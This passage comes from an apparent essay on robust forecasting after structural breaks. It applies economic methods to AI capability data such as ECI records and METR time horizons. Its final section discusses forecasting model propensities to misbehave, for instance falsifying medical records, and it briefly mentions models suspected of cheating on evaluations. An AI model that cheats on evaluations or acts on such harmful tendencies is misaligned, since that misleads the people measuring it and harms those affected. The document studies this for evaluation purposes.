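Forecasting that the latest change will repeat also helps after a trend shifts. If a series that grew by 2 a year starts growing by 5, a forecaster who keeps adding 2 falls another 3 behind every year. One who adds the latest change misses by 3 once and is then accurate again. Hendry (2005), in *Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-correction Systems*, notes that most economic series don't accelerate continuously, so the latest change is a noisy but unbiased forecast of the next one.

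Hendry illustrates the gain with figures based on UK demand for money. The model closes a tenth of any gap each period and has a typical error of 1.5%. If the long-run level shifts by 50%, the model's forecasts for the next period are off by about 5% on average, and they stay that far off in later periods. Forecasting that the latest change will repeat cuts the average error to 0.5% one period after the shift.

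### The cost in noise

The drawback of intercept correction and differencing is easiest to see in a series that varies around a constant mean with independent noise of variance σ². Here ρ is zero, so both methods use the latest value as the forecast.

Suppose the mean shifts by δ. A forecaster who still predicts the old mean makes an error of δ plus the new period's noise, so the mean squared error is σ² + δ². A forecaster who repeats a value from after the shift avoids the δ, but the error now contains the noise from two periods:

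error = εₜ₊₁ − εₜ

Each noise term has variance σ², so repeating the latest value gives a mean squared error of 2σ². This is smaller than σ² + δ² only if the shift δ is greater than σ, the standard deviation of the noise. If there was no shift, repeating the latest value doubles the mean squared error.

Forecasting by repeating the latest change is noisier still. Its error is εₜ₊₁ − 2εₜ + εₜ₋₁, which has a variance of 6σ². In this simple case, the method would be worthwhile only if the shift exceeded about 2.2 standard deviations.

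Castle and colleagues compare robust devices to insurance, because they protect the forecaster after a break but make forecasts less accurate in every quiet period. Hendry adds that this insurance is probably less worthwhile for data that arrive more often. If a series shifts once in ten years, a monthly forecaster accepts the loss of accuracy 120 times per shift, while an annual forecaster accepts it ten times.

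### Averaging the last few observations

Averaging the last m values reduces the noise variance to σ²/m, so the forecast's mean squared error is σ²(1 + 1/m) once all m values come from after the shift. Until then, the average still includes some values from before the shift.

Castle, Hendry and Clements (2014), in *Robust Approaches to Forecasting*, studied a class of devices that smooth a differenced model in this way. For a single series, the formula is

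forecast = A + ρ(yₜ − B)

where A is the average of the last r values and B is the average of the m values before the latest one. With r and m both equal to 1, this is the differenced model. As r and m grow to cover the whole sample, A and B approach the original estimate of the mean, and the forecast returns to that of the original model. The forecaster can choose any point in between.

An exponentially weighted average doesn't need a cut-off. The forecaster moves the previous forecast part of the way towards the latest outcome:

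new forecast = old forecast + λ(latest outcome − old forecast)

Each observation counts 1 − λ times as much as the one after it. After k outcomes at the new level, (1 − λ)ᵏ of the original bias remains. With λ at 0.4, 60% of the bias remains after one outcome and 13% after four.

The table gives the mean squared error of each method's next forecast for a shift of two standard deviations, with σ² set to 1 and the old mean known exactly.

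| Outcomes seen since the shift | Old mean | Latest value | Average of last four | Exponential average (λ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift has occurred | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 5.00 | 6.00 | 5.25 | 5.25 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 2.00 | 3.50 | 2.69 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 1.77 |
| 4 | 5.00 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.32 |

Repeating the latest value works best immediately after the shift becomes visible, but both averages soon do better. If the shift comes after the forecast, every robust device does slightly worse than the old mean, because it has the same bias and more noise.

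A forecaster can also re-estimate the whole model using only recent data. Suppose a forecaster has 50 observations from before a shift and five from after it. The average of all 55 has moved only one-eleventh of the way to the new mean, while the average of the last ten has moved halfway. A shorter window also lets the model's other coefficients adjust, but having less data makes each estimate less precise.

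The Bank of England working paper *Forecasting in the presence of recent structural change* (2010) found that methods that discount older data were preferable to monitoring for breaks, which did no harm but brought little benefit. A forecaster who monitors for breaks uses all the data until a test detects one. The finding makes sense because the test usually needs several outcomes from after the break, and by then an exponential average has already mostly adjusted.

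Smoothing can also make forecasts look more certain than they are. In *Seeing into the Future*, Castle and Hendry found that averaging the last four growth rates, instead of using only the latest, made the prediction intervals much narrower. Narrower intervals are an improvement if growth varies around a stable level. But when they smoothed a random walk, in which every shock is permanent, the intervals were too narrow and the forecasts failed.

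### Pooling forecasts

Pooling means averaging the forecasts of several methods:

pooled forecast = (F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ)/n

Averaging forecasts helps most when some are too high and others too low. In the second period of the first table, repeating the latest value gives a forecast that is 2.5 too low and repeating the latest change gives one that is 2.5 too high, so their average is exactly right.

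In simulations that Castle and Hendry report, averaging the forecasts from an econometric model, a robust device and a simple autoregression (which predicts a series from its own past values) often came close to the best result. They advise removing very bad forecasts before averaging. If one of three forecasts is 30 too high and the others are correct, the average is 10 too high.

### UK output and unemployment after 2008

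Castle and colleagues compared these methods on two UK series during and after the financial crisis. For output, they estimated models on data from 1958 to 2007, then forecast annual growth one quarter ahead from the start of 2008 to mid-2011.

The autoregression had a typical (root mean squared) error of 1.65 percentage points, and its forecasts were 1.13 points too high on average. Intercept correction reduced the typical error to 0.98 and the average error to 0.10. The scatter around the average error also fell, from about 1.20 points to 0.97, although the simple theory predicts that the correction adds noise. The scatter probably fell because the original model's errors were similar from one quarter to the next.

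Another method was a vector autoregression, which predicts several variables from the recent values of all of them. The version used to forecast output also included inflation and interest rates. It was one of the worst methods, but differencing it without changing its estimated coefficients made it one of the best. The model had therefore captured something useful about how the economy moves, even though its growth forecasts kept returning to the wrong level.

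For unemployment, the researchers estimated models on annual data from 1865 to 2008 and forecast the next six years. This time the robust versions did worse:

| Method | Typical error for output growth (percentage points) | Typical error for unemployment (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Vector autoregression | 2.04 | 0.90 |
| The same model, differenced | 1.14 | 1.10 |
| Repeat the latest value | 1.61 | 1.00 |
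| Smoothed device, averages of four values | 1.80 | 1.03 |
| Pooled forecast | 1.16 | 1.00 |

Output fell by 6% during the crisis, but unemployment rose only from 5.5% to 8%. In the early 1990s, a 2% fall in output had raised it from 7% to 10%. Castle and colleagues' model related unemployment to the real interest rate minus the growth rate of output. Both rates fell, so the difference between them changed much less than either did. Economists call it co-breaking when series shift together and the relation between them stays constant. The researchers suggest that co-breaking explains why unemployment was easy to forecast.

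In two other test periods, 1944–1949 and 1975–1980, unemployment did shift, and robust devices forecast best in both. These results support the location-shift theory, although six annual forecasts are a small sample.

A forecaster at the start of 2009 would have found it hard to choose between the methods. Output had collapsed, and past experience suggested that unemployment would soar. Pooling would have been a sensible choice. It came fifth out of thirteen methods for both output and unemployment, while the differenced vector autoregression came third for output but tenth for unemployment.

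Averaging four values gave an even larger typical error for output growth than the uncorrected autoregression did. Growth fell sharply and recovered within a few years, so the average always lagged. All these tests used output figures published in July 2011. A forecaster at the time would have had earlier estimates, and errors in those would have carried over into the robust forecasts.

### Finding a shift in past data

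A forecaster who knows when a shift happened can estimate the new level from all the data since then and ignore the older data. Indicator saturation searches for the dates of shifts automatically.

In impulse-indicator saturation, the forecaster creates one extra variable for each observation, equal to 1 on that date and 0 on every other. A model can't include all of them at once, because there would be more variables than observations. Castle and Hendry, in *Model Selection in Under-specified Equations Facing Breaks*, describe a simple way around this:

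1. Add the indicators for the first half of the data and record those that are statistically significant.
2. Replace them with the indicators for the second half and do the same.
3. Put all the recorded indicators into one model and keep those that are still significant.

If nothing has shifted, the search does little harm. At a 1% significance level, it wrongly picks out about one observation in 100. If a single observation is three standard deviations from where it should be, the search finds it about 70% of the time. By the same approximation, it finds one that is two standard deviations away only about a quarter of the time.

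Step-indicator saturation uses variables that equal 1 up to a given date and 0 afterwards. One step can describe a lasting shift that would otherwise need a separate impulse indicator for every observation since it began. If the search finds the right date, the model estimates the new mean from all k observations after the shift. The mean squared error in the simple case is then about σ²(1 + 1/k), which is as good as with the ideal averaging window.

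In Castle and Hendry's illustration from *Seeing into the Future*, a forecast that leaves out the step is further from the outcome. The model also treats the shift as noise, which makes the prediction interval wider than the range of all the previous data.

These methods don't help much when the shift is in the last observation, because a lasting step and a one-period impulse then fit the data equally well. A measurement error would look the same as a real shift but call for the opposite correction.

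Suppose a series has been steady at 50, the latest figure is 60, and the model closes half of any gap. Its next forecast is 55. There are three plausible explanations:

| Explanation of the 60 | Best forecast | Change to the model's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The mean has moved to 70 | 65 | Add 10 |
| A real but temporary shock | 55 | None |
| A measurement error, with the true value still 50 | 50 | Subtract 5 |

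Intercept correction gives 65 in all three cases. If the figure was a mistake, the correction triples the forecast error, from 5 to 15. Castle and colleagues note that forecasters can use more frequent data and later revisions to tell which explanation is right, but only after a few periods.

Mistakes of this kind were common in the Covid-19 data. *Modeling and forecasting the COVID‐19 pandemic time‐series data* (Doornik, Castle and Hendry, 2021) mentions a spreadsheet error that lost 16,000 UK cases for a week and a sudden addition of 4,445 deaths to New York's figures. A forecaster could have mistaken either for a large change in the epidemic.

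### Short-term Covid-19 forecasts

In March 2020, Castle, Doornik and Hendry began publishing forecasts of confirmed COVID-19 cases and deaths several times a week. They fitted trends to short, overlapping stretches of data, used an algorithm to select where the slope changed, and averaged the results. They then extended the average trend, but damped it so that recent growth wouldn't continue at full strength. They made no assumptions about how the virus spread or whether lockdowns worked.

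Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2020), in *Short-term forecasting of the Coronavirus Pandemic*, compared their forecasts of weekly deaths with those of Imperial College London, which averaged several epidemiological models. The table gives the average size of the error, in deaths per country:

| Week ending | Number of forecasts | Imperial College | Robust forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 April | 29 | 1,072 | 629 |
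| 11 April | 23 | 1,912 | 661 |
| 18 April | 24 | 372 | 372 |
| 25 April | 28 | 946 | 950 |

The robust forecasts were much better until early April, but not afterwards. A few countries had a large effect on these averages, with France and the UK accounting for more than half of the difference in the week to 11 April. The robust forecast for the UK that week was also far too high, at 8,457 deaths when 5,562 occurred, though Imperial College had forecast 13,900.

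Both groups were overconfident. Castle and colleagues' 80% intervals contained only 60% of the outcomes, and Imperial College's 95% intervals contained 65%. A robust device can make the central forecast accurate again while its intervals remain much too narrow.

The developers of the robust method ran this comparison themselves. A separate study, *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, evaluated 15 models run by independent teams from January to April 2021. Pooled forecasts did very well compared with the individual models, but major changes in trend were hard to predict, including the rebound in cases when the Alpha variant spread in March.

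The pandemic also produced a robust forecast that was accurate without explaining anything. In April 2020, an econometric model predicted that 1.55 million people in the UK would be unemployed between April and June, while a robust device predicted 1.32 million. The outcome was 1.34 million (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2021, *The Value of Robust Statistical Forecasts in the COVID-19 Pandemic*). The government had begun paying firms to keep workers on furlough, which broke the usual link between output and unemployment. The robust device contained no information about the scheme, and its forecasts got worse when the government loosened the scheme. The econometric model was more useful for judging what furlough achieved, because it gave a rough estimate of unemployment without the policy.

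### Prediction intervals that adapt

A forecaster can also leave the central forecast unchanged and adjust the interval around it. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) presents a method for doing this with any forecasting model.

The method builds on conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval from past errors. If 90 of a model's last 100 errors were no larger than 8, an interval extending 8 on either side of the next forecast should contain the outcome about 90% of the time. This holds however wrong the model is, provided the errors are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. A location shift violates this condition because the errors after it tend to be larger.

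The adaptive version changes the share of past errors that the interval leaves out, αₜ, after every outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ)

Here α is the target miss rate, missₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast αₜ adjusts. With α at 10% and γ at 0.005, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and each hit raises αₜ by 0.0005, which narrows the next interval. Nine hits therefore cancel out one miss, which keeps the long-run miss rate near one in ten.

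Gibbs and Candès proved that this works for any sequence of data, including one with breaks. If αₜ starts at 0.1, the miss rate over T forecasts differs from 10% by at most

(0.9 + γ)/(γT)

With γ at 0.005, the limit is about 18 percentage points after 1,000 forecasts and 1.8 points after 10,000. A larger γ tightens the limit but makes the width of the intervals vary more.

The guarantee covers only the average over a long period. A method could miss ten times in a row after a break and still meet it by missing less often at other times. The guarantee also depends on making the interval infinitely wide whenever αₜ falls below zero. Such an interval can't miss, but it is uninformative. Suppose a shift makes every new error larger than any on the forecaster's list, and the forecaster never updates the list. With γ at 0.005, the forecaster would miss 23 times in a row before the interval became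 infinite.

In practice the method can do much better, since forecasters can keep adding recent errors to the list. Gibbs and Candès did this when they predicted the daily volatility of 12 stocks. The adaptive intervals kept close to 90% coverage for all of them, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 crisis, when fixed intervals failed. They also simulated the 2020 US election night, with about 3,000 counties reporting from east to west. Coverage of the fixed intervals dropped whenever a new time zone began to report, but the adaptive intervals stayed near 90%.

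How the forecaster measures errors also matters. For the stocks, Gibbs and Candès divided each error by the volatility they had predicted, so that errors from calm and turbulent periods were comparable. Without that step, coverage swung much further from 90%.

Gibbs and Candès also derived limits on errors over shorter periods, but these required strong assumptions, such as knowing the size of the shift. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) presents a method that avoids those assumptions and adapts to shifts whose size changes over time. The original method requires each outcome to be available before the next forecast, and Gibbs and Candès left open the case of delayed or batched outcomes.

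### The first error

All these methods detect a shift only after it has caused a forecast error. Hendry shows that a standard model and a double-differenced device have the same average error if the break comes after the forecast is made, and Castle and Hendry write that no known method protects against such a shift. Adaptive intervals also widen only after an outcome falls outside them.

Avoiding the first error would require forecasting the break itself. *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks* (Castle, Fawcett and Hendry, 2011) sets out the requirements for this. The break must be predictable, and information that predicts it must exist and be available in time. The forecaster also needs a suitable type of model, and must be able to select and estimate it before the break happens. The relevant information may lie outside the usual data, for example in new laws or the outbreak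 of a war.

Even when a break is under way, modelling its progress is not much better than using a robust forecasting device, because the forecaster has to assume the shape of the change and estimate it from very few observations.

The damage from the first error after a break depends on what people decide before they can correct it. A buyer who orders electricity a day ahead loses one day's accuracy when demand shifts. A power company can revise a ten-year forecast after a year, but by then it may have built a power station based on the original.

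## Which of these methods work on AI capability data

Economists tested robust devices on series such as quarterly output, which have advantages that AI capability data mostly lack. Each new output figure arrives on a fixed date and measures the same thing as the last one. The forecaster soon learns how large the error was, and the next forecast covers only a short period, so the correction is still useful.

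### Few and uneven observations

Epoch AI fitted its ECI trend to 13 record-setting models, although ProPakistani reported in June 2026 that the index ranked 198 models. Analysts plot the records because they want to know what the best systems can do, but this leaves out most of the data and produces a series that can only rise. It also favours models that scored well partly by luck and excludes those that scored badly by luck.

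The gaps between records also vary. Epoch AI notes that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, while the second-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months. Its August 2026 table includes six models that raised the record between October 2025 and April 2026, at intervals of 23 to 61 days. To compare these steps, a forecaster has to convert each into a yearly rate, which magnifies measurement errors. If each score is typically off by 1 point, the difference between two scores is off by about 1.4. Over a 28-day gap, that becomes an error of about 18 points a year.

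Old scores can change too. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that one calculation produces all the scores, so a model's score may move slightly when other models join the index. In June, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro's record, 161 to 160. In the August table, GPT-5.5 Pro leads 161.29 to 161.00. Anyone who tests a forecasting method on the August table is using numbers that no forecaster had in June.

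It can also be unclear which version of a model a score describes. Claude Mythos Preview had an early version and a much stronger one that Anthropic gave to partners in April 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), some people thought the model was no better than GPT-5.5 at hacking because they had seen results for the early version, and others because they relied on tests where both models scored near the maximum. Newer, harder tests put the April version about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI published that estimate two months after Anthropic announced the model, and a robust device can't correct an error until someone has measured it.

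### Measurement gets harder at the frontier

Kinniment and colleagues reported in METR's November 2026 update that capabilities were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. To find a model's 50% time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and few such tasks remained for the best models. The longest task in METR's previous collection was 30 hours, and very few were over 16 hours. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 long tasks and used estimates for the rest (METR, 2026).

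METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or about 13 months of progress at the recent pace. Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours. Extrapolating from that figure at the old pace of one doubling every seven months would have given 6.3 hours for Opus 4.6. That is within the interval, so the result alone gave little statistical reason to abandon the old trend.

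Newsroom America reports that METR's update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimated would take people far longer. Longer tasks let METR measure more capable models, but paying several professionals to spend weeks on the same task is expensive, so METR is likely to depend even more on estimated times. Open-ended tasks need someone to judge the answers. In one of them, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

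Results also arrive irregularly. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, partly because people have to review suspected cheating. After an update in May 2026, its list still had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Starting from Opus 4.5's five hours in November 2025, the forecast for a year later is about 50 hours with a doubling time of 109 days and about 83 hours with 89 days. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra had reached tasks of about one working week, or roughly 40 hours.

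The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the ratio between any two horizons would still be correct. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, METR may have hired stronger people for its harder tasks, which would distort the doubling time as well, and ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this.

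### Forecasting the ECI record from August 2025

GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 with an ECI of 150. At 14 points a year, the record should have reached 167.6 by 9 November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch AI's newsletter that week put the new record at 174, so the trend line was 6.4 points too low, or five and a half months behind. A forecast of no change would have missed by 24 points.

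Almost all of this error appeared after June. On 9 June 2026 the trend line was at 161.7 and Fable 5 scored 161.0. A forecaster who checked the trend that day would have seen no reason to change it, and adding the latest error to the November forecast would have lowered it slightly. Epoch AI's own line, fitted to models up to Fable 5, reaches about 168 in early November.

The table shows how the simplest methods would have done in the meantime. The middle column gives the average size of the errors for the six records between October 2025 and April 2026, assuming the forecaster knew each model's release date and updated the forecast after every record.

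| Method | Average error for the next record (points) | Forecast for November 2026 made in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed line from GPT-5 at 14 points a year | 0.9 | 167.6 |
| Latest record plus 14 points a year | 1.2 | 167.6 |
| Latest record plus the latest pace | 1.3 | 161.8 |
| No change | 1.9 | 150.0 |

The fixed line did best, as the theory predicts for a period without a break. Hindsight also helped, because Epoch AI estimated the line's slope of 14 points a year from data that ran to June 2026. A forecaster in August 2025 would have measured nearly 17 points a year starting from o3-mini, released that January, but only about 9 starting from o3, released in April.

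With a pace of 17, the fixed line's average error rises to 1.6 points, while restarting from each new record keeps it at 1.2. The robust version can therefore make up for a badly estimated slope. But these differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores, as Epoch AI's interval for Fable 5 alone runs from 158 to 169.

Repeating the latest pace appears fairly accurate in the middle column only because the next record always came within two months. Its forecast for November 2026 would have gone from 154 after GPT-5 Pro came out in October 2025 to 178 after Gemini 3 Pro six weeks later, then to 161 after GPT-5.3 Codex in February.

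### Adding the error to the right series

Intercept correction would have done much worse with Anthropic's models in April 2026. Mythos Preview had scored 5.8 points above the company's trend on its internal index, the AECI. The next model, Opus 4.7, scored only 1.0 point above the trend, so a forecaster who added 5.8 points to the trend's forecast would have overshot by 4.8 points, compared with a miss of 1.0 without the correction.

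The correction failed because it combined two series, the larger Mythos models and the established Opus family. A forecaster should have added the surprise to forecasts for the larger models. This would have helped, since METR found that Anthropic's later internal models scored too high to be explained by a single step at Mythos Preview.

To choose the series, a forecaster needs some idea of what caused the surprise. If Mythos Preview had done well because of a training method that Anthropic could apply to all its models, raising the forecast for Opus 4.7 would have been right. An outsider in April couldn't be sure whether this was the reason. Averaging the corrected and uncorrected forecasts would have been a reasonable compromise, though it would have overshot by 1.9.

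The same kind of correction would have worked on METR's time horizons. A forecaster in November 2025 who started from Opus 4.5's five hours and expected a doubling every seven months would have predicted 16 hours for November 2026. Starting again in February from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, at the same pace, gives 31 hours, which is much closer to the reported working week. The correction applied to the right series because both the surprise and the forecast concerned the best model from any company. It would have helped even though the 12-hour estimate was very uncertain.

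In January 2026, Cotra made a smaller adjustment. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised this to 24 because recent growth might be faster. Cotra also put a one-in-five chance on more than about 40 hours. By early March, Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative.

### Which methods transfer

| Method | Use on AI capability data | Main reason |
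|---|---|---|
| Starting from the latest record and adding an estimated pace | Works | It limits the damage from a wrong slope |
| Intercept correction | Works with changes | The forecaster must correct the series that shifted |
| Forecasting no change | Fails beyond a few weeks | Capability keeps rising |
| Repeating the latest change | Fails | Short, uneven gaps magnify the noise |
| Averaging recent observations | Works with changes | It helps with the pace but not with the level |
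| Re-estimating from recent data | Works with changes | It needs several models from after the break |
| Pooling | Works | It reduces errors unless all the forecasts share them |
| Indicator saturation | Works only for older breaks | It can't identify a shift in the latest model |
| Adaptive intervals | Fail | They need many more outcomes |

When scores keep rising, an average of recent ones is out of date. In April 2026 the last four ECI records averaged 157.4, but GPT-5.5 Pro had already scored 161.3. Averaging the rate of increase works better. Over the last four gaps between records, the ECI had risen at 18.4 points a year, and extending that from GPT-5.5 Pro gives 171.4 for November, which was 2.6 points too low. One good forecast doesn't prove the method, but averaging over several gaps avoids the large swings that come from relying on a single gap.

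Re-estimating a trend from recent data can give an unstable result. Moving the bend in Anthropic's bent line by one model more than doubled the estimated pace. A forecaster who waits for about six months of new models gets a much steadier estimate, but must use the old pace until then.

Pooling forecasts can't help when they are all wrong in the same direction. In Todd's review of AI forecasts, most groups had expected too little progress, so the average of their predictions would also have been too low. A pool should include at least one method that responds quickly to recent data.

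A series of 13 records provides very little data for indicator saturation. Splitting it in half leaves six or seven models from which to estimate a trend and test for breaks. Using all 198 ranked models would provide more data, but that list mixes large models with small, cheap ones, so the analyst would also have to account for size and developer.

For adaptive intervals, the shortage of outcomes can be calculated. The guarantee of Gibbs and Candès limits how far the miss rate can be from its 10% target. After 13 outcomes, even with the fast adjustment rate γ = 0.1, the limit is

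(0.9 + 0.1)/(0.1 × 13) = 0.77

or 77 percentage points, so nearly any miss rate would satisfy it. With the slower rate used earlier, γ = 0.005, the limit is above 100 points and rules out nothing. The method would suit something that a company measures every day, such as how often a monitor flags a deployed model.

### Predicting one measure from another

When METR can't measure a model's time horizon, forecasters can try to infer it from a capability index. After a break, this works only if the two measures shift together (co-break). Epoch AI reports that when it launched the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of the time horizon.

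*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* applied the idea to the AECI. A straight line relating the index to the logarithm of the 50% horizon accounted for more than 99% of the variation. It predicted horizons of 18.8 hours for Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview. At an 80% success rate, the predictions were 2.6 and 5.5 hours. METR could not have confirmed the 40-hour figure because the longest task in its collection took 30 hours.

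A close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two measures that rise steadily over the same period will fit each other well. A harder test is whether a change in one predicts the change in the other. Opus 4.6 scored 5.9 ECI points higher than Opus 4.5, which implies 1.2 doublings in time horizon. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, so the predicted horizon for Opus 4.6 is 11.4 hours. METR's central estimate was about 12.

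The rule also does fairly well for OpenAI. Epoch AI's November newsletter gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 169, 19 points or 3.8 doublings above GPT-5. METR's revised horizon for GPT-5 was 3.6 hours, so the predicted horizon for GPT-6 Astra is about 50 hours, compared with a reported horizon of a working week.

The rule does worse across companies. Predicting Opus 4.6 from GPT-5 gives a time horizon of only 7.7 hours, about a third below METR's estimate. Models from different companies with the same general score can differ in how well they handle long software tasks. Three comparisons with such uncertain horizons can't show how well the rule works, but they suggest that a forecaster should start from an earlier model by the same developer.

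Less encouragingly, Epoch AI found that the ECI's growth rate rose by 90% in April 2024, while the time horizon's rose by 40% in October. Suppose the ECI had been rising by 10 points a year and the horizon doubling twice a year, which fits the five-point rule. After those accelerations, the ECI would rise by 19 points a year and the horizon would double 2.8 times. Someone still using the rule would expect 3.8 doublings a year, one too many. The estimated breaks are uncertain, so the two measures may have moved together more closely than this, but a forecaster should recheck the ratio between them whenever the pace changes.

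Pretraining loss doesn't co-break with capability. Reasoning models raised capability with hardly any change in loss, and when OpenAI's loss began falling faster in 2026, the ECI didn't accelerate to match.

Measures from outside the laboratory can shift for reasons other than a change in capability. After Anthropic gave partners access to Mythos Preview, the number of serious software vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI cautions that this may partly reflect spending, since Anthropic was providing up to $100 million in credits for the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding, so the count alone doesn't show how much of the rise came from greater ability.

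### Benchmark horizons and work inside companies

The inferred horizons are far longer than the tasks AI agents reliably complete inside OpenAI and Google. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons at an 80% success rate for the same models and found that the ECI-derived estimates were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those from Google's. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, the ECI method gave a horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam's ratios for that estimate imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

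Naam took the OpenAI data from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The results varied greatly by type of work, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs, but only about a quarter of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). Without human help, they finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. The 50% horizon for such work would therefore be around two hours, much longer than 12 minutes but far short of a week.

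An earlier OpenAI post from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), announced a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim is compatible with the later figures if agents succeed at some long tasks and fail at many short ones.

Part of the gap probably comes from how METR and OpenAI time their tasks. METR mostly times outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers in Kwa and colleagues' comparison. If OpenAI timed its tasks by how long its own researchers would need, that difference alone could reduce the gap from 33-fold to between about two- and seven-fold.

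Naam also considers the objection that some of the tasks may have been impossible. If 15% were, an agent would have to complete 94% of the rest to succeed at 80% overall. In the predictions for Mythos Preview, going from 50% to 80% success shortens the horizon about sevenfold. On the S-shaped curve that METR fits, going from 80% to 94% shortens it by the same factor again. This sevenfold effect from impossible tasks, combined with a fivefold effect from timing, would explain the whole gap for OpenAI. But the 15% is only an illustration, and the true share could be much smaller.

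Naam's more serious finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted. If the gap were constant, a forecaster could divide every benchmark horizon by 33 and still predict growth correctly. If this finding is right, however, the two measures grow at different rates, and a forecast of real work based on the ECI gets worse over time.

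Four months is a short period, and the mix of tasks was changing. OpenAI noted in September that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work. If researchers assign harder tasks as the agents improve, success rates will rise more slowly than ability. Testing each new model on the same set of real tasks would separate changes in ability from changes in task difficulty. Until someone publishes such results, forecasters have good reason to use benchmark trends only for benchmark-like tasks and to estimate the trend in everyday work from data on that work.

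### Seeing a break in advance

None of these methods prevents the first error after a break. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry's six conditions for forecasting a break amount to having the right information in time and being able to estimate a suitable model beforehand. Possible early signs of a break in AI capabilities meet these conditions to different degrees.

People inside an AI company can measure the loss of an unreleased base model before reinforcement learning turns the model into a product, and OpenAI has published the loss of a model it had not released. A low loss is a good reason to expect a stronger model, but it doesn't show how much stronger, because the relation between loss and capability has already shifted.

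Outsiders can learn more about planned computing power, since data centres take a long time to build and companies often announce them. But METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration, so computing plans would not have helped predict it. They may be more useful for predicting a slowdown if a company can't get the chips for its next training run.

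The effects of new training methods are even harder to predict. OpenAI had its first convincing results with reasoning models in mid-2023, more than a year before it released one. Its staff therefore knew about these results long before the public did, but they had no earlier change of that kind from which to estimate the size of the jump. Fine-tuning small models can help predict a particular skill in larger ones, but so far only over modest increases in computing power.

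An announced delay comes closest to meeting all six conditions. When Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone its next pretraining run, forecasters learned the delay's cause and minimum length in advance, and could estimate its effect from the recent pace of progress. They would still have to guess when the delay would show up in released models.

The most direct early sign is the score of a model that already exists. In November 2026, Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the AECI, 6.9 points above the newly released Fable 5.2. That gap equals half a year of progress at the old pace. Anyone who knew the score could raise their forecast for Anthropic's next release before making the first error. However, Anthropic might not release that model, or might improve it first. For example, the early version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5 at hacking, but the version Anthropic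 gave its partners was far better.

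## Predicting a more capable model's behaviour from earlier tests

A developer could forecast a model's abilities perfectly and still not know how it will behave. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes what a system can do (its capabilities) from what it tends to do (its propensities). For example, a model may be able to falsify medical records but never do so.

Tendencies are harder to put on a scale than abilities, because more ability is normally better, while many tendencies can be too strong or too weak. An assistant that takes too many risks deletes files it should have kept, and one that takes too few keeps stopping to ask permission. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) sets out a mathematical model for measuring tendencies, which includes a common model of ability as a special case. Each test item has a range of suitable levels of the tendency instead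 of a single difficulty.

### Unable or unwilling

How often a model misbehaves depends on ability as well as tendency:

rate = share of tasks that offer an opportunity × chance that the model can take it × chance that it does so if it can

Two older models could both have a clean record for different reasons:

| Model | Tasks with an opportunity | Able to take it | Takes it if able | Rate of misbehaviour |
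|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, unable | 10% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Older model, unwilling | 10% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Successor to the unable model | 10% | 80% | 5% | 0.4% |

The successor has the same tendency as the model it replaced, but it would misbehave about 12 times in 3,000 tasks. A forecaster who took the earlier model's record as evidence of good character would have predicted no misbehaviour.

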